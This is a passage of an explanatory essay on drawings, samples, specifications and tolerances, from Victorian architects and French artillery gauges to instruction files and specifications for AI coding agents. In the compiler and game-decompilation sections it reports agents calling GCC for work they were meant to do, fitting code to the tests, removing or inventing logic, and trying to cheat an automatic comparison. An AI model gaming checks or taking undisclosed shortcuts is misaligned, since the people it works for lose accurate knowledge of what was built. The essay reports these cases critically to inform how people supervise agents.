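Draughtsmen also write the important dimensions on the drawing as figures. They often add a note forbidding anyone to measure the paper instead, because somebody may have changed a figure without redrawing the line. A builder who finds no figure should ask the designer rather than guess. Draughtsmen usually give each dimension in only one place. Repeating it in another view can expose a mistake, but if somebody corrects only one copy, the builder may find two different widths for the same door.

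By the 1890s, a major contract at an architectural firm needed more than 3,500 drawings on average, according to an estimate in the University of Canterbury's *working drawings copies and specifications*. The total may include sketches and presentation drawings as well as sections, structural plans and details of windows, doors and fireplaces. Fixed-price contracts were one reason for the number. Another was that buildings now contained things that no mason knew how to make by custom. Carpenters and stonemasons added their own drawings, often full-size and on paper from large rolls, according to NEDCC, an American centre for conserving documents.

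An office had to keep all these sheets consistent, and Middleton describes how in *The Preparation Of Working Drawings Part 2*, a manual from the early twentieth century. The general drawings were at an eighth of an inch to the foot. Details of features such as a bay window were drawn at half an inch to the foot and took their main dimensions from the general drawings. Mouldings were drawn full-size and took their positions from the half-inch details. If the rough walls were already up, Middleton thought it safer to measure them.

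The larger scales were used because they reduce the effect of drawing errors on the building. An error of a hundredth of an inch, about the width of a pencil line, becomes nearly an inch on the building at 1:96 and about a quarter of an inch at half an inch to the foot. On a full-size detail it remains a hundredth of an inch, so the detail served the same purpose as the old mason's template.

The builder and client signed the contract drawings, and after that both had to agree to and initial any change. Everyone else worked from copies. A junior could trace a drawing by hand, but many London offices made sun prints by laying an ink tracing over light-sensitive paper and exposing it to light. Each print reproduced the tracing without the mistakes a copyist might make, and the office could make as many as it needed for the contractor and the local authorities.

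Cheap copies also meant more out-of-date drawings could be lying around. Middleton's answer was a "Register of Drawings", a small book that listed each sheet's number, date, subject and scale, who drew it, and when and to whom the office sent it. In the sample page, number 94 is a drawing-room bay window and number 95 is the builder's tracing of it. Number 107, a tracing of the ground floor plan, went to the heating engineers. If the architect changed the bay window, the office could see at once from the register who had the old version. Middleton warned that the register was useless if draughtsmen forgot to write the number on the sheet, as they often did.

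### Samples and what they carry by accident

Middleton didn't think drawings were good enough for carving. An ornament with faces pointing in every direction can't be designed properly on a flat sheet, and curves that look graceful on paper may look worse in stone. For ordinary work, the architect set aside a sum of money and specified the carving in words. For important work, it was best to make a small model, and if the carver made it, the architect had to approve it before the carving began.

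An approved sample can settle many things that drawings can't, such as the choice of tempered glass for a facade. The architect keeps a pane, and the builder's glass has to match it.

A disadvantage of a sample is that it also has qualities nobody chose. A drawing contains only what somebody decided to put on it. If it doesn't give the colour of a brick, the builder knows that the colour is open, or at least that he should ask. A sample brick has a colour, a texture, a weight and perhaps a thumbprint from the person who moulded it, and nothing on the brick shows which of these the architect cares about. A bricklayer knows from experience to ignore the thumbprint. Damage to a sample can also be passed on to work made from it or checked against it. Robertson says craftsmen took great care not to chip or dent the "master" edges they used for testing, and a factory that makes its gauges from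 a master pattern faces the same risk.

A good reason to use both a drawing and a sample is that the faults in a drawing are mainly things its maker forgot to include, while those in a sample are mainly features that were included unintentionally.

### A C compiler built against another compiler

People who instruct AI agents have equivalents of each. An interface definition lists the requests that one program may send to another and the form each reply must take. A data format lists the fields in a record and what each may contain. Both are like drawings in that somebody chose every item in them, and a computer can check whether the work conforms. A mock-up of a screen or an example of a finished report is more like a sample. So is a reference program, an existing program whose behaviour the new one has to match. It is much more useful than a sample brick because it can produce a new example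 for any input.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early 2026 project at Anthropic that used a reference program on a large scale. Carlini asked 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, to write from scratch a C compiler that could compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini settled some of the design in advance but put most of the effort into tests.

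At first the agents worked from test suites with hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could take a different failure. The Linux kernel, however, was effectively a single huge test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, picked at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test program could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. If one file in a thousand is at fault, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in about ten tries. This let each agent look for a different bug in a different part of the kernel. The method missed some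 faults because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs took a further search.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processor and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites, but it wasn't a full replacement for GCC. Although Carlini had assigned one agent to improve the efficiency of the compiled programs, they still ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. The comparison with GCC couldn't help with this because it tested only whether the kernel worked, not how fast it ran.

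The agents also used GCC in a way Carlini hadn't wanted. On one common family of processors, Linux starts up with 16-bit code that has to fit within 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes, so their compiler calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. An agent that can run an old program for comparison can also use it to do the work, so an agent told to replace the program may end up depending on it.

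Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner considered the project a milestone and compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. The design closely followed GCC and LLVM, another established system. Lattner was sure that the model had seen both in training, so the agents knew more about GCC than the test program showed them. Some of their choices seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside the test suite. The compiler's list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this. Much stronger models have come out since, so the limits of Opus 4.6 don't show what an agent could build now. But agents may well still tend to fit the examples they have, because examples don't show which of their features are essential.

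### Rebuilding games from the finished program

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games use an even stricter comparison. A game's buyers get the compiled program but not the source code it came from. In "matching decompilation", people write new source code that compiles, with the original tools and settings, to exactly the same bytes as the game that shipped. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis on rebuilding a 1999 snowboarding game. Lewis explains that even the order of the processor's instructions has to match.

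This used to be slow work. The administrator of decomp.dev, a site where volunteers shared tools and tracked their progress, said that a moderately sized game took several contributors years. In October 2026 the site announced that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had broken down, as Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the change partly to better models and partly to the existence of an answer key. An agent can compile its attempt, compare it with the original and try again for hours without a person having to grade anything. (TechSpot also points out that many of the games in the news already had five or six years of volunteer work behind them.)

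Comparing work with a reference can give an agent more than a pass or fail result. The system in *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* reports where the first mismatch occurs and accepts a change only if it measurably improves the match.

Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, set four agents to rebuild a popular shooting game without such a check, three to write code and one to review it. After four weeks they had covered about 80 per cent of the game. It started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. The code was very easy to read, but it was wrong. The agents had used incorrect data types, invented some logic and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that took orders of magnitude longer.

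The reviewing agent could consult the original game at any time. But Heumann had also asked for a modernised game that would run on other systems, so some departures from the original were intended, and nobody had defined which. The reviewer accepted changes whenever a worker had written a comment justifying them, instead of comparing the code with the original game.

Heumann postponed the modernising and added an automatic comparison with the original. The agents first tried to cheat it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, but by October 99 per cent of the game's functions (the units that make up a program) were present and 83 per cent matched byte for byte. Heumann called the game fully playable. He estimated that the work used 600 to 700 billion tokens. It cost about €1,200 with subscriptions. The check may not explain all of the improvement,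 because Heumann didn't run the two methods side by side and the project had more agents later on, but having the original was clearly not enough until somebody turned it into a test.

Compiling usually discards the names and comments that make code readable, so a byte-for-byte match doesn't show that the new code is readable. Lewis also wants it to look like something a programmer of the period would plausibly have written, which a person has to judge. An exact match also has to reproduce the original's mistakes. Heumann had hoped to fix security holes in the old game, but a function that matches the original byte for byte has the same holes.

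### A mapping and forty invoices

For the invoice job, the user can prepare both a drawing and a set of samples. The drawing is a field-by-field mapping, a table that shows where each item in the old database goes in the new one and what happens to it on the way. Part of it might look like this:

| Old field | New field | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| INV_NO | Invoice number | Copy as text and keep any zeros at the front |
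| INV_DATE | Issue date | Change day-month-year to year-month-day |
| DUE_DATE | Due date | Copy, with the same change of format |
| AMT | Amount | Divide by 100, because the old program stored cents |
| STATUS | Status | O becomes open, P becomes paid, D becomes disputed |
| CUST_NO | Customer | Keep every old account separate |

The samples are 40 old invoices that the user has converted by hand and checked against the copies customers received. At five minutes each, the work takes a little over three hours.

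Suppose the old program stored credit notes, which record money the company owes a customer, as positive amounts with a C in another field. Whoever wrote the mapping was thinking of invoices and left that field out. The agent follows the mapping exactly and turns a $200 credit into a $200 charge, so the customer's balance is wrong by $400. If one of the 40 samples is a credit note, the agent will find −200 in the sample and 200 in its own output, and it can report the conflict on the first day.

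With only the samples, an agent could make a different mistake. If all 40 invoices happen to be due 30 days after issue, it could reasonably write a program that adds 30 days to the issue date. The program would get every sample right but give the wrong date to every customer with 60 days to pay. The mapping's DUE_DATE row prevents this. The mapping also has a rule for disputed invoices (D), however rare they are. If 240 of the 240,000 invoices are disputed, a random choice of 40 will include none of them about 96 per cent of the time. The user should therefore pick the 40 deliberately and include the oddities the accounts department remembers, such as part payments and at least one invoice each for the father and the son.

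The user also needs enough views of the whole result. If the agent merges the father's account with the son's, the number of invoices and the total owed stay the same, so checking them doesn't reveal the mistake, just as a square plan and a square front elevation don't show whether an object is a cube. A list of balances by customer reveals the merger, as a side view would reveal the object's shape. If the father owes $300 and the son $200, the list has two accounts in the old program and one account owing $500 in the new one.

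The mapping will probably change during the three days. Say the user adds a row for credit notes on the first evening, when the agent has already converted 60,000 invoices. If each version of the mapping has a number, and the agent records that number on every invoice it converts, it can find the ones to redo with a single query. The user should also take the old version out of the folder. Even then, an agent may lose track of the current version. Heumann's agents drifted from their instructions as they worked, sometimes leaving a function unfinished to start another, so they received an automatic message every hour to reread the document. Heumann found that this worked well for the rest of the project.

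The old billing program can serve as a reference because it can supply a balance for every customer to compare with the one in the new database. But a new database that matches the old program exactly will have the same duplicate customers, and the accounts department will still have to decide which pairs to merge.

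## Writing the specification

In 347/346 BC the Athenians planned a storehouse at Piraeus for the ropes and sails of their warships. Its specification survives on a marble slab, which the Institute for Advanced Study catalogues as *IG_II(2)_01668* under the names of Euthydomos and Philon. The Roman general Sulla later burned the building down, but in *Études sur l'architecture grecque*, Choisy studied its design from the specification. Archaeologists found the remains about a century after Choisy's study, in 1988 and 1989, according to ToposText's *Arsenal of Philon*.

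Philon's specification gives the building's length as 400 Greek feet and its width as 55. A scholar could reconstruct the building from the words alone, but the specification also requires the contractors to follow a model that the architect would show them, along with the written terms and measurements.

The specification for a wall can set the quality of the bricks, what goes into the mortar, whether work must stop in a frost, and how to test the result. It can also set which document takes precedence when two conflict. If the drawing shows a 9-inch wall and the specification requires 13½ inches, the builder will price the thinner wall while the client expects the thicker one. Contracts often rank the documents in advance so that neither side can choose which one to follow.

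### Bartholomew's stock of clauses

General contractors made this kind of writing a regular part of an architect's work, and handbooks soon followed. *How to specify* (Gelder, 2008) describes an early and popular one, Alfred Bartholomew's *Specifications for Practical Architecture* (1840). Bartholomew complained that most specifications of his day had "a coarse style of vagueness", which left builders free to imagine what the writer meant. He warned that a single ambiguous word could be worth thousands of pounds.

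Bartholomew's main advice was that architects should copy the relevant parts of earlier specifications, improve them, and add whatever the new job required. Describing one material exactly could take eight or more words, and an architect who reused a description could refine it each time. Bartholomew numbered his clauses so that a later specification could refer to one, such as the clause on rubbish, by its number.

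He also left blanks in his clauses. Clause 1001 calls for a brick drain 12 inches across, running from one blank to another. Anyone who reuses the clause has to fill in the blanks, whereas an architect who copied a finished specification might easily copy the old drain's route too.

Bartholomew's strongest recommendation was never to describe several things of different qualities in one paragraph. Suppose a clause requires all bricks and tiles to be new and red, except at the back of the house. A builder could read this as allowing the bricks and tiles at the back to be old, yellow, or both. Two separate clauses would remove the doubt, though they would repeat a few words.

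Gelder points out that Bartholomew said nothing about taking out clauses that the new job doesn't need, which matters just as much.

Thomas Donaldson's *Handbook of Specifications* (1859–60) was meant to replace Bartholomew's book. It reprinted 46 specifications from real projects, including the Houses of Parliament, and left readers to find what they could use. Bartholomew's book nevertheless went through two more editions, and Gelder presumes that readers preferred its numbered clauses.

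Donaldson's more lasting point was that the detail in a specification should depend on who would read it. A builder of high established character might not need very minute description, he wrote, but an architect could not be too careful with a stranger. Public boards often hired strangers because they took the lowest bid and trusted a strict contract to make up for the risk. Donaldson thought this was a mistake, since even an elaborate specification left "a wide door" open to fraud and bad work.

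An AI agent, however well it knows the trade, is a stranger to the firm in this sense.

### Directions, not suggestions

In his 1913 textbook, Richard Kirby told engineering students to write short sentences, use few commas and "Give directions, not suggestions". He also wanted them to use as few pronouns as possible. Pronouns can be ambiguous, so a builder told to set a post in concrete and paint it when it is dry might paint the post or the concrete.

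A specification can be too brief. A 1914 article signed Tom Thumtack recalled an engineer's specification for a dam "to be built like the first dam only a damn sight better".

In 1939 the American architect Horace Peaslee proposed writing specifications without sentences. Where an older specification had "Waterproofing shall not be applied at temperatures lower than 50 degrees F.", Peaslee wrote "Temperature for application: 50°F. - minimum." The heading names the property and the entry gives its value, so a reader can quickly find the value or notice that it is missing. The method spread fast in the United States, and according to Gelder, standard specifications worldwide now use it. But Gelder adds that it can improve a specification only if the specification is already technically sound.

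### Four kinds of clause

Bartholomew's drain also illustrates the main choices a specifier has. His clause gives the bore and requires 4-inch brickwork, which is a **prescriptive** requirement because it fixes what the builder must use or do. A **performance** clause would give the flow the drain must carry and require it to hold water for an hour with one end plugged. A clause that **refers to a standard** would require pipes that meet a published document, such as those issued by ASTM, an American standards body founded in 1898. Bartholomew's clause also requires a **named product**, "Parker's cement", on the inside.

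An inspector can check a prescriptive clause with a ruler, and a builder can price it without designing anything. This makes it a good choice when the designer knows more than the builder. But if the builder follows it exactly and the drain still floods, the builder has done what he promised, and any dispute is over who should pay for the designer's mistake. The clause also rules out better methods that the designer didn't know about.

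A performance clause lets the builder choose the method, which is an advantage if he knows more about drains than the client. The quality of the work then depends on what the test covers. A drain that holds water for an hour on the day it is finished may crack in the first frost, and if the test doesn't cover frost, the builder has no contractual reason to consider it.

Referring to a standard takes one line and brings in pages of detail that specialists have already argued over. It fails if the two sides use different editions, if the standard offers several grades and the clause doesn't name one, or if the builder never opens the standard.

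Naming a product settles qualities that nobody could list, much as an approved sample does. The client then depends on one maker, who may raise the price, change the recipe or go out of business. Specifiers often add "or equal", but then someone must decide which of the product's qualities a substitute has to match. Kirby advised against naming brands or prescribing methods.

The US Defense Department had long bought equipment under detailed military specifications, many of which dictated materials and processes. In June 1994 the defense secretary, William Perry, told the armed services to state the performance they needed instead. They could use a detailed military specification only as a last resort, and only with a waiver. The department cancelled thousands of the old documents, which made it easier to buy commercial parts.

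Critics replied that commercial electronics go out of production long before a warship or an aircraft does. They also thought the old specifications contained lessons from past failures that new contractors would have to learn again. In 2005 the department dropped the waiver requirement, so its managers could again choose a detailed specification where they thought a programme needed one. The reform's savings are hard to estimate because defence budgets and the electronics industry were both changing quickly at the time.

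### Standing instructions for agents

Programmers who use agents now keep a stock of clauses much like Bartholomew's. They put it in a text file in the project's folder, and the harness loads it at the start of every session. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) recounts that one common format, AGENTS.md, began as OpenAI's format for its Codex agent and that rival tools adopted it voluntarily. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file.

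Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) recommends including only what a model can't reliably find out for itself. "Handle errors appropriately" is useless, because the model already knows that it should. A useful rule gives the exact error code to return for each kind of failure. Microsoft's sample rules include all four kinds of clause:

- Run a particular script instead of editing generated files by hand (prescriptive).
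- Keep every change to the database compatible with the previous version of the program (performance).
- Use the software version given in a particular file (reference).
- Use MSTest, Microsoft's own testing tool, for new tests (named product).

Agents do follow many such rules. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked real work instead of test tasks. They turned written instructions into small checking programs and ran these on 6,541 changes agents had made in 268 projects. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed, so an average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether agents will follow a particular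 rule.

It is much less clear whether the files improve the work. Gloaguen and colleagues gave four agents 138 programming tasks from projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks with the developers' file than with no file, which could easily be chance. They solved 2 points fewer with an agent-generated file than with no file, which could also be chance. Both kinds of file made the agents take more steps and raised the cost, by up to 19 per cent for the developers' files and by an average of 23 per cent for the generated ones.

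Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models. Claude Code passed the tests in 53 per cent of runs without a context file and 56 per cent with one, while Codex went from 59 to 57 per cent. The study had only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. Khatri found that the near misses were mostly engineering failures, such as a bug in an otherwise complete feature, which knowing more about the project wouldn't have prevented.

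These experiments are a poor test of clauses that supply local knowledge, such as the line about duplicate customers. Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote every task into a detailed, standardized description before the agents saw it, which left few gaps for the file to fill. Khatri did find one case where a local fact seemed to help. One project's file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran it an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7. This was an exploratory finding from five tasks.

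### Do long files hurt?

Anthropic advises users to keep an instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files "reduce adherence". The experiments don't clearly support this claim. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines, although the rule it tracked was deliberately trivial. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length on success either. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) gives an example of a real file with 1,477 lines, including 22 on the product's key features, which don't help an agent fix a bug.

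In July 2026 Anthropic also removed more than 80 per cent of the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its newest models and measured no loss on its coding tests, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the instructions had therefore stopped helping, at least on those tests, though this doesn't show that they did harm. Anthropic did find that a single request might contain contradictory instructions, such as one to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another not to add comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so.

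On this evidence, the most certain harm from a long file is the extra cost. The file's effect on how well agents follow the rules is uncertain, and probably depends more on whether the rules conflict than on how many lines there are.

A greater danger is that old clauses stay in the file. Microsoft describes people adding a rule after a model makes a mistake, then leaving it in place when a better model arrives. Bartholomew's method has the same weakness, because copying is easy and deleting requires a decision. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that when Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex an outdated instruction file, the agents followed it in about 90 per cent of choices, unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix.

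Even an up-to-date rule can be wrong for the task at hand. In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani gives the example of a file that tells the agent to always run the tests before saving its work. An agent that has only corrected the documentation will still run them all.

An agent may not open a document that its instructions refer to. In another experiment that *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites, agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. A user who writes "follow the accounts manual" should therefore not assume that the agent will read it. It is safer to copy the relevant lines into the instructions, with the manual's date so that somebody can tell when they are out of date.

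Compliance may also weaken over a session as long as three days. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* found that it tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session. Heumann's hourly reminder is one remedy, and another is to have a program check that the agent follows the rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool that turns written rules into automatic checks. Compliance reached 88 per cent with the checks, compared with 67 per cent when the same rules were only in the agent's instructions.

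### Specification toolkits

An instruction file covers every job in a project, but each new job needs its own specification. Several companies now offer toolkits for writing one with an agent. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* describes the company's toolkit, Spec Kit, which has four phases. First, the user explains what they want and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification. The user then supplies technical constraints, and the agent writes a plan. Next, the agent divides the plan into small tasks that it can test separately, and finally it carries them out. The user is supposed to check the result of each phase before the next one starts.

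Here the builder writes the specification and the client approves it, which reverses the usual roles. John Nash's architect wrote down everything that could occur and gave it to the builder.

Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, make the fullest case for working like this. They want every significant change to start from a written specification, which the team stores and reviews as carefully as the code. If the two disagree, the specification wins, and the team either rebuilds the code or openly amends the specification. They predict four benefits:

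- Agents' work will be more consistent.
- Reviewers will get through more of it, because they can check evidence against the specification instead of reading all the code.
- Newcomers will take over more easily.
- Each specification will make the next job cheaper to supervise.

Díaz and colleagues say these are unvalidated predictions. The best evidence so far comes from *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, online discussions and an analysis of 266 active public projects.

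Most practitioners thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team that made its own comparison over several months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The same team found that working from specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found fewer bugs per thousand lines in projects with better specifications, but the correlation was only −0.18, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. It may also arise because careful teams write both better specifications and better code.

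The prediction about review looks doubtful. Most people who used these toolkits read their specifications only in part or had other agents review them, and nearly everyone relied on tests that agents had written. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and comparing them won't reveal it. The user's approval is the only point where somebody who knows the business could notice the mistake, and that step is easy to skip when the specification is long.

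Some organisations found it easier to share work. One product owner said he could finally see what the developers were doing. Sharing became easier mainly where specifications passed between people in different roles. Developers working only with other developers noticed less change.

A specification saves work on later jobs only while it is still accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78 per cent of the specifications in their sample contained details of how to build the software, despite guidance in the two main toolkits to leave these out. Users often added them to supply information the agent lacked, such as how an internal system worked. But three-quarters of the specifications with these details named things such as particular functions, files or software versions, which can change while the program's purpose stays the same. About 82 per cent of the specification files had only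 one recorded version, though this overstates how many were never updated, because moving a file to an archive erases its recorded history.

An example from Agarwal and colleagues also shows the problem with always treating the specification as correct. The specification requires the program to log users out after 30 minutes, but the program does it after 60. The program is wrong if the agent ignored the specification, but if the team later chose 60 and forgot to update the specification, following Díaz and colleagues' rule would undo a deliberate decision. A check can reveal the disagreement, but somebody has to know which number the team wants.

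### WiseSpec

A more direct way to test whether specifications matter is to improve them and see if the agent does better. *WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) presents a system that improves specifications for programming tasks. The system starts from the original task description, searches the existing code for relevant information, and fills in a specification template with nine main headings and seventeen subheadings.

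Next, the system checks the specification by writing a program and a set of tests from it, then running the tests on the program. If any test fails, the system treats this as a fault in the specification and classifies it as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity. It then revises the specification and tries again, keeping the best version so far and a record of revisions that didn't help.

Tian compared WiseSpec with three other agents on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks, using two models. WiseSpec solved the most tasks every time, by an average of 13 percentage points. Much of that margin comes from two weaker agents. Compared with Claude Code alone, it averaged about 5 points. On the hardest benchmark, with the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate rose from 53 to 56 per cent.

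These gains may not all come from the specification. WiseSpec also searches the code, writes its own tests and gets several attempts, any of which could help an agent even if the task description were unchanged. Tian compared only the complete system with the other agents, so we don't know how much of the gain came from better wording. The gain was smaller with the stronger model, which suggests that stronger models may already work out much of what the specification adds, though one comparison is weak evidence.

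The system can also misjudge a specification. If it misreads the task, it can write a program and tests that share the misreading, and the program will pass. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It repeatedly corrected specifications that agents then used to write programs and tests. The programs improved and more of the tests were valid, but the tests still caught few of the planted faults.

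### "Handle old currencies sensibly"

The user in the invoice example has written this line in the agent's instructions. The company bills mostly in dollars, but before 2002 it billed some European customers in German marks and Italian lire. The new billing program accepts only currencies still in use, so these invoices must be entered in euros. The user could replace the line with any of the four kinds of clause.

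| Kind | Clause | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Divide each line in marks by 1.95583, round it to the nearest cent and store it in euros. | Three lines of 10 marks add up to €15.33, but their total of 30 marks converts to €15.34. Lire aren't covered. |
| Performance | Each invoice must show its original total and currency, and a euro total within half a cent of the official conversion. | The totals could be right and the separate lines wrong. |
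| Reference to a standard | Convert old currencies under European Council Regulation 1103/97. | The regulation has the rounding rules, but the rates are in another one, 2866/98, which the agent has to find. |
| Named product | Use the currency converter built into the new billing program. | The converter might use its own rounding, or might not include lire. |

Combining them works better than using any one alone. The performance clause states the result and gives the user something to check. Citing both regulations settles the rates and the rounding. One prescriptive sentence can tell the agent to convert the total first and put any rounding difference on the last line. The user has no reason to name a converter, since any correct one will do.

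*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests testing wording like this before relying on it, by giving the specification to two agents separately and checking whether their results agree. Here, both agents could convert the same 50 old-currency invoices. If one puts the odd cent on the last line and the other ignores it, the clause is ambiguous. The test takes the user only a few minutes.

But both agents could make the same mistake. They follow a mapping that divides every amount by 100, because the old program stored euro amounts in cents. Nobody used hundredths of a lira, so the program may have stored lire as whole numbers. If it did, an invoice for 500,000 lire would become 5,000 lire, or €2.58 instead of €258.23, and the two agents would agree on the wrong amount.

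If the user had included an invoice in lire among the 40 samples, it could have exposed this. The agent would then have a sample that shows 500,000 and a mapping that gives 5,000, and would need to know which to follow. The agent shouldn't always follow the samples, because they might all happen to be due in 30 days when other invoices aren't. In one more line, the user can tell the agent to follow the samples for amounts, because they match what customers received, and the mapping for everything else.

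## Setting tolerances and acceptance tests

The user's specification lets the euro total on each old-currency invoice differ from the official conversion by up to half a cent. This allowance is a tolerance, the stated range within which a measurement may differ from its target. Without one, the two sides can only argue about whether the work is close enough. French artillery officers argued about this with their suppliers for much of the eighteenth century, and *Engineering the Revolution* (Alder, 2010; first published in 1997) traces the modern idea of tolerance to these disputes.

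### Two rings for a cannonball

Early in the century, a cannonball's diameter could be off by 20 per cent either way, according to Baudin's (2014) *Review of "Engineering the Revolution" by Ken Alder*. A ball that was too big wouldn't go into the barrel, and one that was too small left a gap that let gas from the explosion escape instead of pushing the ball.

Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval, who began reforming the French artillery in the 1760s, needed the gap between ball and bore to be small. He had shortened the barrels of field guns to make them light enough to keep up with the troops. Berkowitz and Dumez (2016), in *The Gribeauval system, or the issue of standardization in the 18th century*, explain that a shorter gun loses range and accuracy unless the balls are round and fit the bore closely.

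Inspectors of cannonballs already had a ring as wide as the gun's bore, and they refused any ball that wouldn't pass through it. They relied on an experienced eye to decide whether a ball was too small. A review of Alder's book in the London Review of Books describes how Gribeauval's officers added a slightly smaller ring that the ball must not pass through. They also introduced equipment for detecting balls that weren't round. The arsenal at Strasbourg made all the gauges, so inspectors in different towns applied the same limits.

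Each province had its own units of length, so Gribeauval imposed a single standard and sent copper measuring rods to every arsenal. Officers began systematically checking all deliveries. One captain was amazed that a wheel rim from Auxonne now fitted a hub from Strasbourg or Metz.

The closer fit meant that gunners could no longer load the red-hot balls they sometimes fired, because iron expands when heated. Gribeauval's opponents complained about this, and Berkowitz and Dumez accept that the complaint was justified.

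### Blanc's musket locks

The gunsmith Honoré Blanc applied the same methods to the lock of a musket, the mechanism that fires it. This was harder because a lock has many small moving parts and small private workshops made them. The workshops filed the parts of each lock until they worked together, so a part from one musket was usually no use in another. *Tolerances* (Baudin, 2023) quotes a 1790 memorandum in which Blanc complained that no two workshop dies cut screws to exactly the same size.

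Blanc's remedy was to specify the dimensions that mattered, such as a screw's length, diameter and thread. He also saw that no workshop could match a dimension exactly and that small variations did no harm. He made gauges to check whether each part was within limits, instead of measuring it.

Thomas Jefferson, then the American ambassador, visited Blanc's workshop in July 1785 and found the parts of 50 locks sorted into compartments. He assembled several locks from pieces picked at random. "They fitted in the most perfect manner", he wrote home in a letter that Brand quotes in *Digression 1*.

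### Why the engineers wanted gauges

One explanation for tolerances is technical. Baudin suggests that when instruments were crude, people noticed only the differences large enough to matter. Better instruments revealed harmless differences too, so manufacturers had to decide which to ignore.

Alder's explanation is political. State engineers were in conflict with the merchants who held the contracts and the artisans who did the work. The engineers thought both groups were dishonest and suspected some inspectors of being too close to the people whose work they judged. Drawings and gauges left less room for anyone's judgement. When artisans found ways around the rules, the engineers made the rules stricter.

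Both inspectors and suppliers had power. Officers who tested muskets could jail a supplier, and some did. Merchants could appeal to the royal court or sell to buyers in the Americas, who had lower standards, and gunsmiths could riot with their own guns. In principle, a gauge also gave suppliers some protection, because an inspector with a grudge couldn't easily refuse a ball that passed through one ring and stopped at the other.

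After the Revolution, Blanc set up a factory at Roanne that made 10,000 locks a year, although its workers still did a lot of filing by hand. Jean-Jacques Gassendi, whom Napoleon put in charge of the artillery, thought imperfect parts were acceptable if the whole gun worked. He arranged tests of Blanc's locks, and by his results perhaps only 3 per cent were interchangeable. Brand accuses him of subverting the tests, while the London Review of Books calls the facts ambiguous. The factory closed in 1807.

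Gassendi had a reasonable point about what to test, however he handled the tests themselves. A soldier needs a gun that fires, and interchangeable parts help only when something breaks. If an army rarely repairs guns in the field, it may be wasting money on a tolerance tight enough for any part to fit any gun.

### Gauges for workers, inspectors and disputes

The American army wanted to repair guns in the field, because it had lost many in the War of 1812 for lack of matching parts. In 1819 it ordered 1,000 rifles from John Hall, who made them at the Harpers Ferry armoury in Virginia. Hall used 63 gauges, in three matching sets. Workers had one set, inspectors had another, and the third was a master set for checking the other two when they disagreed.

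A master set was necessary because gauges wear. Each part checked rubs away a little metal, so the gauge's holes grow and its plugs shrink. At the armoury in Springfield, Massachusetts, the steel patterns that guided workers' files wore down and the parts became less alike, according to the National Park Service's *Making Guns*. A careful worker with a worn gauge could have a whole day's output refused. But if the inspector had used the same gauge, neither of them would have found the error.

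Gauges didn't end disputes or dishonest dealing. In the 1870s, production managers at the Singer sewing machine company were still sending inspectors angry memos about parts the managers thought were close enough. Robbins & Lawrence, a Vermont gunmaker, expected to lose about 38 per cent of its government rifle work to bad material and workmanship. Alexander's *Tool of the Month* quotes a memoir by Richard Lawrence, one of the founders, which says that when the California gold rush made guns scarce, the firm mixed its second-quality parts with good ones and sold the guns at the full government price.

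### How tolerances add up

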